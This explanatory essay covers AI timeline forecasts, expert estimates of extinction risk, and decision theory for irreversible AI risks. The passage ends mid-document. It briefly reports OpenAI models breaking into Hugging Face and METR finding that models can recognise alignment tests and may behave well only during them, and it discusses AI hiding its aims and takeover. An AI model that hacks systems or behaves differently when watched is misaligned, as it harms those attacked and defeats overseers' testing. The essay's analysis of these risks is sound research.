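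Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

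The change in slope may owe little to AI. Pachocki credits most of it to long-term research and spending on computers, and a smaller part to automation, although he says AI has made real contributions to the design of the newest models. gw (2026), a commenter on LessWrong, gives a similar account in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is partly catching up and won't continue at the same rate.

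The loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable because of its later training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which he published on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Companies also test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Loss is useful for comparing one company's models, but it is a poor guide to when any particular ability will appear. Pachocki himself says it was not clear in advance which abilities would come at which score.

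### Scenario models

Scenario models turn such measurements into a sequence of dated events. The AI Futures Project's original model for *AI 2027* first estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, partly by extending METR's trend. It then estimated how much AI would speed up research at that point, and how long each later step towards superintelligence would take at the higher speed.

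When the danger could arrive depends mostly on whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find. Suppose AI needs ten more doublings of some measure of ability, and the next doubling takes four months. If every doubling takes the same time, all ten take 40 months. If each takes 80 percent as long as the one before, they take about 18 months. If each takes 110 percent as long, because the easy ideas have gone, they take more than five years. Nobody knows the true figure, and METR's comparison of two periods at one company can't establish it.

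In late 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model that put the full automation of coding around 2030, about three years later than in the original story. It moved its estimates earlier again in 2026 as AI models improved. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the 2025 model, with eight parameters. In February 2026 this version predicted that AI would do 99 percent of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

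Other people have given much earlier dates. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's internal figures and estimated that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's estimate and adds that METR's twofold speed-up is several months ahead of the original *AI 2027* timeline. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, but a company's goal shouldn't count as an independent forecast.

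The serious estimates of when AI research could be automated run from 2027 to 2032. These dates are only for when AI gains that capability, and the later steps in a scenario are much less certain. *AI 2027* relies on guesses about how officials would react to a warning, whether the AI would hide its aims and whether China would agree to a treaty. It includes a second ending in which people regain control, to show that the measurements don't settle what happens next. The title led readers to take 2027 as the prediction, when even the group behind it thought a later year was as likely.

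### Forecasting platforms

Sites such as Metaculus ask many people to forecast the same event, combine their answers and score each person once the outcome is known. The sites can then give more weight to people with good records. The method has worked well for elections and economic figures, where forecasters find out within months whether they were right.

Forecasting on Metaculus works less well for AGI, because its questions must be ones that somebody can settle. Its best-known AGI question asks for a system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour conversation test and assemble a model car, but a system could be extremely dangerous without being able to assemble a model car. In 2020 the combined forecast was about half a century away, and by 2025 it had moved to the early 2030s. That may be a sensible response to new evidence, but it means that either the early forecast or the later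 one was badly wrong, and forecasters could not be scored on which it was.

The platforms don't independently confirm the other methods either, because their users have read METR's graphs and *AI 2027*. If METR's tasks exaggerate what AI can do, the scenario models that extend METR's results and many of the forecasts on Metaculus will contain the same error.

Betting on an AI catastrophe is difficult because someone who correctly predicts one might not survive to collect. In 2014, a LessWrong reader proposed getting around this by paying Musk $100 upfront, with Musk paying him a "squillion dollars" if there was no AGI in ten years. Musk never took the bet, which he would have lost in 2024.

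### How AI does at real work

High test scores can exaggerate how useful AI is at work. In March 2026 METR reported that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the code that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

Progress on tests may also depend on what developers train their models to do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It did not speed up on the fourth, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on that kind of work.

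AI also does much worse on AI companies' everyday work than METR's tests would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their staff's work. At 80 percent success, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for badly specified requests. Extending METR's tests gives estimates more than 30 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario's estimate was more than 100 times too high.

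Part of the gap comes from how people measure the time a task takes. METR times a generally skilled programmer, while the companies' staff know their own systems and can be up to ten times faster. Naam also concedes that a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. AI would close that gap in two years at the faster rate and four at the slower one. His stronger finding is that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Five months is a short record, but if this slower growth continues, AI will take over research years later than the test scores suggest.

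The evidence from real work therefore supports the later estimates for automating AI research more than the earlier ones, but it doesn't suggest that automation is far off. An assistant that often makes mistakes can still speed up research a great deal if people correct it. METR found that most of Anthropic's speed-up already came from this kind of assistance, with little fully independent work by the AI.

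### What the dates leave out about danger

An AI system can do serious harm before it is good at everything. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the same month that METR reported only small gains by leading models in its AI research contest. Hacking, like mathematics, suits AI because it is clear at once whether an attempt has worked. A forecaster who waits for AI to become a competent all-round employee could miss when it becomes a dangerous hacker or biologist.

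Equally, a long task length doesn't make a system dangerous. METR's graph shows what a model can finish when asked. Two models with the same task length could still differ completely in whether they pursue aims of their own, what people have given them access to, and how quickly people could stop them.

People outside the companies will probably learn of a dangerous ability late. According to The Indian Express, the systems behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased models it had finished training between July and October. METR could see them because Anthropic gave it access. Tests of a model's behaviour are also becoming less reliable as models improve. In November, METR reported that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of their alignment from tests of their ability, often because something in the test looked fake. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave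 well only during the test.

The last date to act matters most to anyone who wants to prevent the harm, and it depends on how quickly people respond as much as on how quickly AI advances. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told reporters he was worried about how hard it is to know when AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, and how little time that leaves for countries to coordinate, according to The Star.

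Suppose governments would need three years to agree on limits and enforce them, and the limits have to be in place before AI can do AI research by itself. If AI can first do this in 2032, governments have until 2029 to start. If it can first do this at the end of 2027, they needed to start by the end of 2024.

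## What a 10 to 20 percent chance means

Musk's best-known estimate of the risk from AI is 10 to 20 percent, and he has usually given it without a time frame. People now tend to repeat it as the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Musk used it in roughly that sense in one interview, but at other times he attached it to much vaguer outcomes.

### Which outcome, and by when

In Riyadh in October 2024, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports no period for that estimate. In the same interview, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything a person can within a year or two, and anything all people together can do about three years after that. So he may have had a short period in mind, but he did not say so.

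Musk gave a period in March 2025, when US senator Ted Cruz asked him on Cruz's podcast how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes him as answering "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" and adding "in five to ten years". The transcript published by The Singju Post (2025) has only "Likely, maybe 10%" and "Actually 10 years". That transcript is probably missing a few words, because Musk went on to call the glass "80 to 90% full", which leaves a 10 to 20 percent risk.

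| When | Bad outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI "goes bad" | None | 10 to 20% |
| March 2025 | Killer robots annihilate humanity (Cruz's words) | Five to ten years | 10 to 20% |
| Later in 2025 | A situation "like Terminator" | None | 10% |
| July 2026 | Killer robots end humanity (the interviewer's words) | Ten years (also hers) | "Not zero" |
| September 2026 | A bad outcome | None reported | About 10% |

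The third row comes from PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* (2025), a collection of quotations from video. The last row comes from Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026), a Russian report of an interview with the state broadcaster China Media Group.

In July 2026 Musk neither confirmed nor withdrew the figure. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the interviewer, Minton Beddoes, supplied even the period, adding "in 10 years" when she asked about boarding a rocket. However, according to the summary above the shorter transcript, *Elon Musk on AI*, Musk maintained the figure.

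By September 2026, retellings of the estimate omitted most of the hedges. Cruz told the talk show *The View* that Musk had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. TMZ reported this in *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026), under a headline about a 20 percent chance of "Killing Us All". TMZ also dated the podcast to January, ten months after its release.

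If extreme prosperity is 80 percent likely and annihilation 20 percent, there is no chance that AI will be merely disappointing. These odds also fit awkwardly with Musk's view, in July 2026, that people were unlikely to still be in charge in 2036. If "unlikely" means less than even odds, most of the futures in which people lose control must be among the 80 to 90 percent he counts as good. If that loss of control would be permanent, and if permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe even when people live in comfort, Musk's own views imply an existential risk above 50 percent.

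### The same chance as a yearly rate

A total chance can be turned into an annual risk rate if the danger is assumed to be the same every year. With a rate of r, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is that number multiplied by itself T times. The total chance of catastrophe, p, is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − r)^T

and solving for the rate gives

r = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

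A 15 percent risk over ten years leaves an 85 percent chance of survival. The tenth root of 0.85 is about 0.984, so the risk is about 1.6 percent a year. That is roughly the chance that an American man in his early sixties will die within a year.

| Chance over ten years | Annual rate | Chance over 30 years at that rate | Chance over 75 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 27% | 55% |
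| 15% | 1.6% | 39% | 70% |
| 20% | 2.2% | 49% | 81% |

If the 15 percent were spread over 75 years instead, the rate would be only about 0.2 percent a year. A listener who hears "15 percent" and assumes the wrong period can therefore misjudge the yearly risk by a factor of seven. Even Musk's answer to Cruz allows a wide range of yearly rates, from about 1.0 percent (a 10 percent chance over ten years) to about 4.4 percent (a 20 percent chance over five years).

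### When the danger comes all at once

A constant rate suits asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one year as in the next. It may not suit AI, because many arguments that AI is dangerous concern a single transition, the arrival of systems much more capable than people.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years, and a 25 percent chance that it goes permanently wrong if they do. The ten-year risk is 0.6 × 0.25, which is again 15 percent. But if superintelligence is certain to arrive within thirty years, the thirty-year risk is 25 percent instead of the 39 percent in the table. The risk then stops rising, because people who have come through the transition safely are past the danger.

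These two models lead to different advice about delay. If every year carries the same 1.6 percent risk, a delay achieves nothing. If the danger lies in the transition, a delay helps as long as people use the time to reduce the 25 percent risk. In that case, several quiet years before superintelligence arrives would not be reassuring.

The yearly risk could also rise over time. According to TRT Haber, Musk said in September 2026 that the risks would keep growing as models improved unless people took more precautions. If the yearly risk doubled every year and the ten-year total were still 15 percent, the risk would be low for most of the decade, rising from about 0.016 percent in the first year to nearly 8 percent in the tenth.

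### Panels and surveys

The newest large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). In May and June 2026 the institute asked a standing panel how likely it is that AI will kill more than 10 percent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100 if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median estimates for those years were 1, 5 and 10 percent.

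Because the panel answered for three dates, its implied yearly rates can be worked out.

| Period | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.11% a year |

The rates are rough, since the median answers for different dates may come from different people. Still, the experts do not seem to expect a constant yearly risk. With rapid progress, the yearly risk implied by their answers falls by about half after 2050, as it would if much of the danger came during the transition.

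Musk expects rapid progress, so the right-hand column is the fair comparison. It implies a risk of about 2 percent by 2035 for an event that would leave most people alive. The risk Musk gave Cruz was five to ten times as high, and it was the risk that everyone would die.

The estimate depends even more on the event than on the expert. The same panel gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. A newspaper could truthfully report that experts think an AI disaster is likely or very unlikely, depending on which event it means.

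*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much the survey method can affect the estimate. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for the paper over several rounds and gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A catastrophe meant roughly a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina passed the second threshold. Eighteen independent risks of 10 percent would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely. The risks overlap, so the combined figure should be lower, but the Forecasting Research Institute panel's estimates imply only about 15 percent by 2031 for a disaster with a lower threshold. Experts who rate alarming possibilities one at a time may give probabilities that imply a higher total than they would estimate directly.

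The best-known survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), had 2,778 respondents in October 2023. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but according to its October 2025 *FAQ*, the results were still to come.

One of the 2023 questions asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of disempowerment. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered it. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If nine people answer 5 percent and one answers 100, the median is 5 and the mean is 14.5. Musk's range includes the researchers' mean and is two to four times their median.

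That question doesn't specify a time period. Grey and Segerie cite a nearly identical figure from the same survey for the next 100 years, a mean of 14.4 percent. The researchers surveyed may think almost all the danger falls within that period, or they may not have paid much attention to the time frame.

In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, specialists and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results, published in 2023. The specialists put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the specialists' figure was about 3 percent and the superforecasters' was below half a percent.

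The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics 0.12 percent. When the organisers asked instead a broader question, about an event that killed more than 60 percent of people within five years, the figures rose to 32 percent and 1 percent.

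### Individual estimates

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave one of the clearest individual estimates, naming both the event and the period. Responding to Jacob Coxon's resignation, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His employer had little to gain from the answer, but he did not show how he arrived at it.

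Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, has put the risk at roughly 10 percent over three decades, according to IBTimes UK. If the risk is the same every year, his estimate implies about a third of the yearly risk that Hubinger's does, although a headline could give both as 10 percent.

Other well-known figures measure different things. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a disaster people later recover from. Grey and Segerie list a 2023 estimate of 46 percent from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, whenever it is built. He put the chance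 of an AI takeover at only about 20 percent. The same list runs from below 0.01 percent for LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Estimate | Event | Period | Chance | Yearly rate if constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2025 | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5 to 10 years | 10 to 20% | 1.0 to 4.4% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 1.0% |
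| Hinton | AI contributes to human extinction | 30 years | About 10% | 0.35% |
| 2026 panel, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | To 2050 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2026 panel, slow progress | The same | To 2050 | 1% | 0.04% |
| Concerned experts in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2100 | 20% | 0.3% |
| Sceptics in the 22-person study | The same | To 2100 | 0.12% | 0.002% |
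| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 5% (median) | Cannot be calculated |

Musk's estimate is therefore high even among people who worry about AI, though Hubinger's shows that he has company inside the industry.

### Why the estimates are weak

An insurer can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn every year. AI has never ended a civilisation, so forecasters have to borrow a base rate from something similar, and their answer depends on what they pick. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of roughly 0.01 percent a century. But every other human species that *Homo sapiens* met has died out. Neither comparison obviously fits AI.

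Good forecasters cannot easily make up for this, because superforecasters earned their reputations on short-range questions and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. Events will not settle the matter soon either. If humanity is still here in 2035, Musk can say that he always thought this 80 to 90 percent likely. Someone who started out thinking that a ten-year risk of 15 percent and one of 0.5 percent were equally likely to be right would, after a safe decade, still give the higher figure about a 46 percent chance.

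The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In a test connected with the 2022 tournament, members of the public gave a median risk of 5 percent when asked one way. When the organisers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Wording affects experts' answers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date AI researchers gave for machines matching people moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour.

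The estimate also depends on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for the researchers. The organisers changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later, which may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably also more worried than most. Selection can affect expert panels too, since a specialist who spends months forecasting existential risk is likely to take it seriously already.

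Repetition can make a number look better supported than it is. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and 90 percent of the answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published figures. Someone who checks Musk's estimate with a chatbot may therefore mistake the old poll results for independent support.

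The sceptics' 0.12 percent is the median of a small group's guesses, and the decimal places make it look more precise than it is. Musk's range is better in this respect, although he has not explained whether he is unsure where the risk falls between 10 and 20 percent or just means about 15.

### Why decisions still need a number

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Without a good comparison class or a tested theory, they said, a probability mostly reflects how a person feels. They are right about the evidence, but refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem, because a government that spends nothing on a danger is acting as though its probability were close to zero. Grey and Segerie accept that nobody can know an objective probability of doom, but still consider experts' subjective estimates important for setting priorities.

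Some decisions depend only on whether the risk passes a threshold. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the risk is constant over time, a 20 percent chance over ten years is just above that threshold, and a 10 percent chance over ten years is well below it. But the threshold is meant for disasters with survivors, so it is surely too lenient for extinction.

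Other decisions barely depend on the exact figure. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an average of 120 million lives if the risk were 15 percent, and about 960,000 if it were the sceptics' 0.12 percent. Both figures justify a serious effort, but the larger one would justify much more sacrifice. An estimate has to come with reasons, because the same arithmetic could make any invented danger look urgent. Even a tiny made-up probability can give a large number when multiplied by 8 billion.

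Splitting an estimate into parts makes the reasoning behind it easier to check. In the transition example, someone who finds 15 percent absurd has to say whether the 60 percent chance of superintelligence or the 25 percent chance that it goes wrong is too high. Measurements of AI progress are evidence about the first, and tests for hidden aims are evidence about the second. Musk did not split his figure this way when he gave it to Cruz or in Riyadh, so it is hard to tell what evidence would change his mind.

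## How to decide when a mistake could not be corrected

Whether a 10 percent chance of failure is worth taking depends partly on whether the failure could be corrected. Musk based his 2017 case for regulation on this point. He told US governors that governments could react late to cars and aircraft without lasting harm, but that by the time anyone reacted to AI it would be too late. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk warns AI is a 'fundamental risk'* quotes him as calling AI "a rare case where I think we need to be proactive".

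His conclusion depends on several unstated premises, including that the first serious harm from AI could be the permanent one. If smaller failures come first, governments can react to them, as they did with aircraft. So far, smaller failures have come first. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody died, and within weeks members of Congress and AI companies' staff were asking for government action. The premise could still hold for a system that hides its aims, because its first failure might be the permanent one.

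Musk also assumed that regulators could tell in advance what to forbid. The British academic David Collingridge pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but that by the time people know what it will do, it is hard to control. As Amodei explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic faced this problem in 2023 and 2024. It thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risk, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Musk's first request to the governors was similarly that government begin by learning as much as possible about AI.

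The argument also assumes that a premature rule is easier to undo than a premature AI system, which is usually true because a legislature can repeal a law. Finally, it assumes that the rule binds everyone who could cause the harm, but Musk was speaking to the governors of American states, whose laws apply only within their own borders.

### What it is worth to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry in France, explained the problem with comparing only the expected costs and benefits of an irreversible action. Suppose the owner of an ancient forest expects to earn slightly more from timber than from visitors. If she fells the trees and visitors would have brought in far more, she has lost that income for good. If she waits a year, she will know more and can still fell them. Keeping the forest is therefore worth more than the comparison of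 expected earnings suggests, and this additional value is called its option value. Li reports that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea in 1994 to any commitment that is irreversible, uncertain and open to delay, and concluded that such commitments should have to meet a much higher standard than usual.

The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose one is worth 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not, there is a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe, and nobody can take back a launch. Launching now is worth, on average,

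0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

Now suppose the developer could wait a year. The delay would reduce the value of a safe system by 10, but the developer would learn whether the system was safe and could scrap it if it wasn't. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5, nearly twice as much as acting now.

| Situation | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| A bad launch is permanent, and the year reveals the truth | 45 | 85.5 |
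| The developer can withdraw a bad launch at a loss of 20 | 94 | 85.5 |
| A bad launch is permanent, and the year teaches nothing | 45 | 35.5 |

If the developer can withdraw a bad launch, launching the system is the easiest way to find out whether it is safe. Software companies do this when they release a program early and fix the faults users find. If the developer waits a year and learns nothing, it loses that time and then takes the same risk.

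The choice doesn't depend much on the 5 percent estimate. If the year reveals whether the system is safe, waiting is better as long as the chance that it is unsafe is above about 1 percent, so two people who put that chance at 5 and 20 percent should both wait. How much the developer learns during the year matters more. If the chance of catching an unsafe system is c, waiting is worth 85.5 − 50 × (1 − c), which is more than launching now when c is above 19 percent. Tests that missed four out of five unsafe systems would still barely justify the wait.

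These numbers are invented, and the −1,000 for human extinction is the hardest to defend, because most people would put it much lower. At −2,000, launching now would have a negative expected value, and if waiting a year also taught us nothing, the best choice would be never to launch.

### When somebody else might launch first

Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning applies only to decisions that people are free to postpone, and AI developers say they are not free to postpone theirs. The founders of rival labs have each argued that having a careful competitor is better than having none. We can use the example to test that claim.

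Suppose there is an even chance that a rival launches its own system while the developer waits, and call the value of the rival's launch R. Waiting is then worth

0.5 × 85.5 + 0.5 × R

Launching now is worth 45, so waiting is worse only if R is below 4.5. If the rival's system is as likely to be safe as the developer's, R is 45 and waiting is worth about 65, so the presence of a rival isn't enough to justify racing. R falls below 4.5 only if the rival's system has more than about an 8.7 percent chance of being unsafe. A developer who justifies racing by saying "they are more reckless than we are" therefore has to believe that the rival's system is nearly twice as likely to be unsafe as its own.

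Even that sum favors racing too much, because it assumes that launching first stops the rival. If the rival would launch its dangerous system anyway, the rival's risk remains and launching first adds another 5 percent. Anyone who wants to race has to explain how winning would prevent the other launch. A first launch might take the rival's customers or produce an AI that could defend people against worse ones, but a company in another country with government backing might carry on regardless.

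But a company that cares only about its own success sets R, the value of its rival's success, at zero. Waiting is then worth 42.75, slightly less than launching, so the company launches even though people in general would be better off if it waited.

If the company were sure that its rival would wait, it would rather wait too, because waiting would be worth 85.5 and launching only 45. With R at zero, it needs to be only about 53 percent confident that the rival will wait. This is milder than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement even when the other keeps it, though commentators often call it one, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Here, companies mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. But if being first brought a private prize of 50, launching while the rival waited would be worth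 95, and this would be a true prisoner's dilemma. Inspections would then not be enough, and somebody would have to punish companies that broke the agreement.

Staff at several labs told the US government in July 2026 that competition stops any one lab from slowing down alone. A trustworthy agreement might fix that, but investors, customers and the best recruits all go to the leading company, so a lab would probably gain a lot by breaking the agreement.

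### Maxipok and the precautionary principle

Some philosophers think ordinary cost-benefit sums are the wrong tool when the loss could be existential. Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In the example, launching now gives a 95 percent chance of an OK outcome and waiting for the truth gives 100 percent, so maxipok favours waiting and ignores the cost of 10.

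His reason is the number of people who could live in the future. If that number is 10¹⁶, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point saves 100 million lives on average. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule that people should choose the action with the best worst case. Nobody can eliminate existential risk, so the worst case of every action includes extinction. Bostrom points out that people who follow maximin should therefore assume extinction is coming and start partying.

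Critics object that maxipok lets a tiny reduction in existential risk outweigh nearly any harm to people alive today. A government could use the rule to justify mass surveillance if that cut the risk slightly. Bostrom accepts that there are other moral aims and offers the rule only as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. The rule also gives little help if futures vary smoothly in value, as Forethought's researchers argue, because it treats a barely acceptable future and a magnificent one as equally OK.

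For AI, the more practical difficulty is that delay can raise existential risk as well as lower it. A pause might let a reckless developer catch up, or prolong a period in which anyone could engineer a disease and AI had not yet produced the defence. In either case, maxipok would favour moving faster. Two people who follow the rule can therefore disagree about a pause, and they would have to settle the disagreement by estimating probabilities.

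The precautionary principle has more influence on law. Under the modest version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, so an AI developer would have to show that its system was safe before launching it. The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a similar attitude in 1979. As Li describes it, his "heuristics of fear" gives disproportionate weight to irreversible catastrophes.

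The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. A country that refuses nuclear power because of the risk of an accident may burn more coal, which also kills people. Banning a new AI system might likewise lead to deaths that the system would have prevented. Sunstein still supported a narrower principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign reliable probabilities.

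His objection works against anyone who counts the danger of acting but ignores the danger of waiting. It is weaker when one danger is much greater than the other, as many people think extinction is compared with a delayed medicine. The strong version also sets a burden of proof that developers can't meet, because no company has a test that could prove a very capable system safe. Waiting would then become a permanent ban, which supporters of the strong version may want but should argue for openly.

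### The irreversible costs of delay

Deaths during a delay in AI development cannot be reversed. Amodei makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, so a year's delay would lead to 60 million more deaths. If that delay reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, 80 million of the 8 billion people alive, and would be worth it even without counting future generations. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the delay. But a delay that did not reduce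 the risk would only lead to more deaths.

The harm from a delay may also be smaller because new models are only part of what medicine needs. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through regulators, and he wants them to move faster. A company could keep using existing models to search for drugs while it held back more capable ones, so delaying those models by a year would not necessarily delay treatments by a year.

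Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, examined how much extinction risk people should accept for the sake of growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society chooses the number of years T for which to run the AI, and tries to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c × e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving T years at an annual risk rate of δ. The second is u, the well-being people get from yearly consumption, which starts at c and grows at rate g. The best time to stop is when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, which here is ten times. At the start, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

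The answer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. By then people would consume about 55 times as much, and society would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, having accepted a risk of about 4 percent. Jones also found that people should tolerate much more risk if AI lengthens lives, because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Somebody who expects 40 more years, and would get 80 if AI went well, breaks even at a 50 percent chance of immediate death.

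Jones's model is the best available defence of Musk's willingness to take the risk for the sake of abundance. But it assumes that society can run dangerous AI for decades and then stop at the best time. It also assumes that studying the problem longer doesn't reduce the risk, so Jones compares using AI only with never using it. The example of the one-year wait suggests that using it later and more safely can be better than either.

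*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models a society that learns over time how dangerous a technology is and can't undo all of the damage if a disaster happens. In their model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. AI's rapid improvement would then be a reason to slow adoption, contrary to the common argument that it leaves no time to hesitate. Without regulation, firms that don't pay for all the damage they may cause will adopt the technology too quickly.

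Neither paper models a foreign rival, but a shift of power to one may also be irreversible. A country that led in AI for long enough might write the rules for everyone else. Amodei gives this as one reason to build AI, since he says that not building it would leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Technological leads have usually worn away, as the American lead in nuclear weapons did within a few years, but people who expect AI to improve itself think a lead in AI might last.

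### "Pacing the Frontier"

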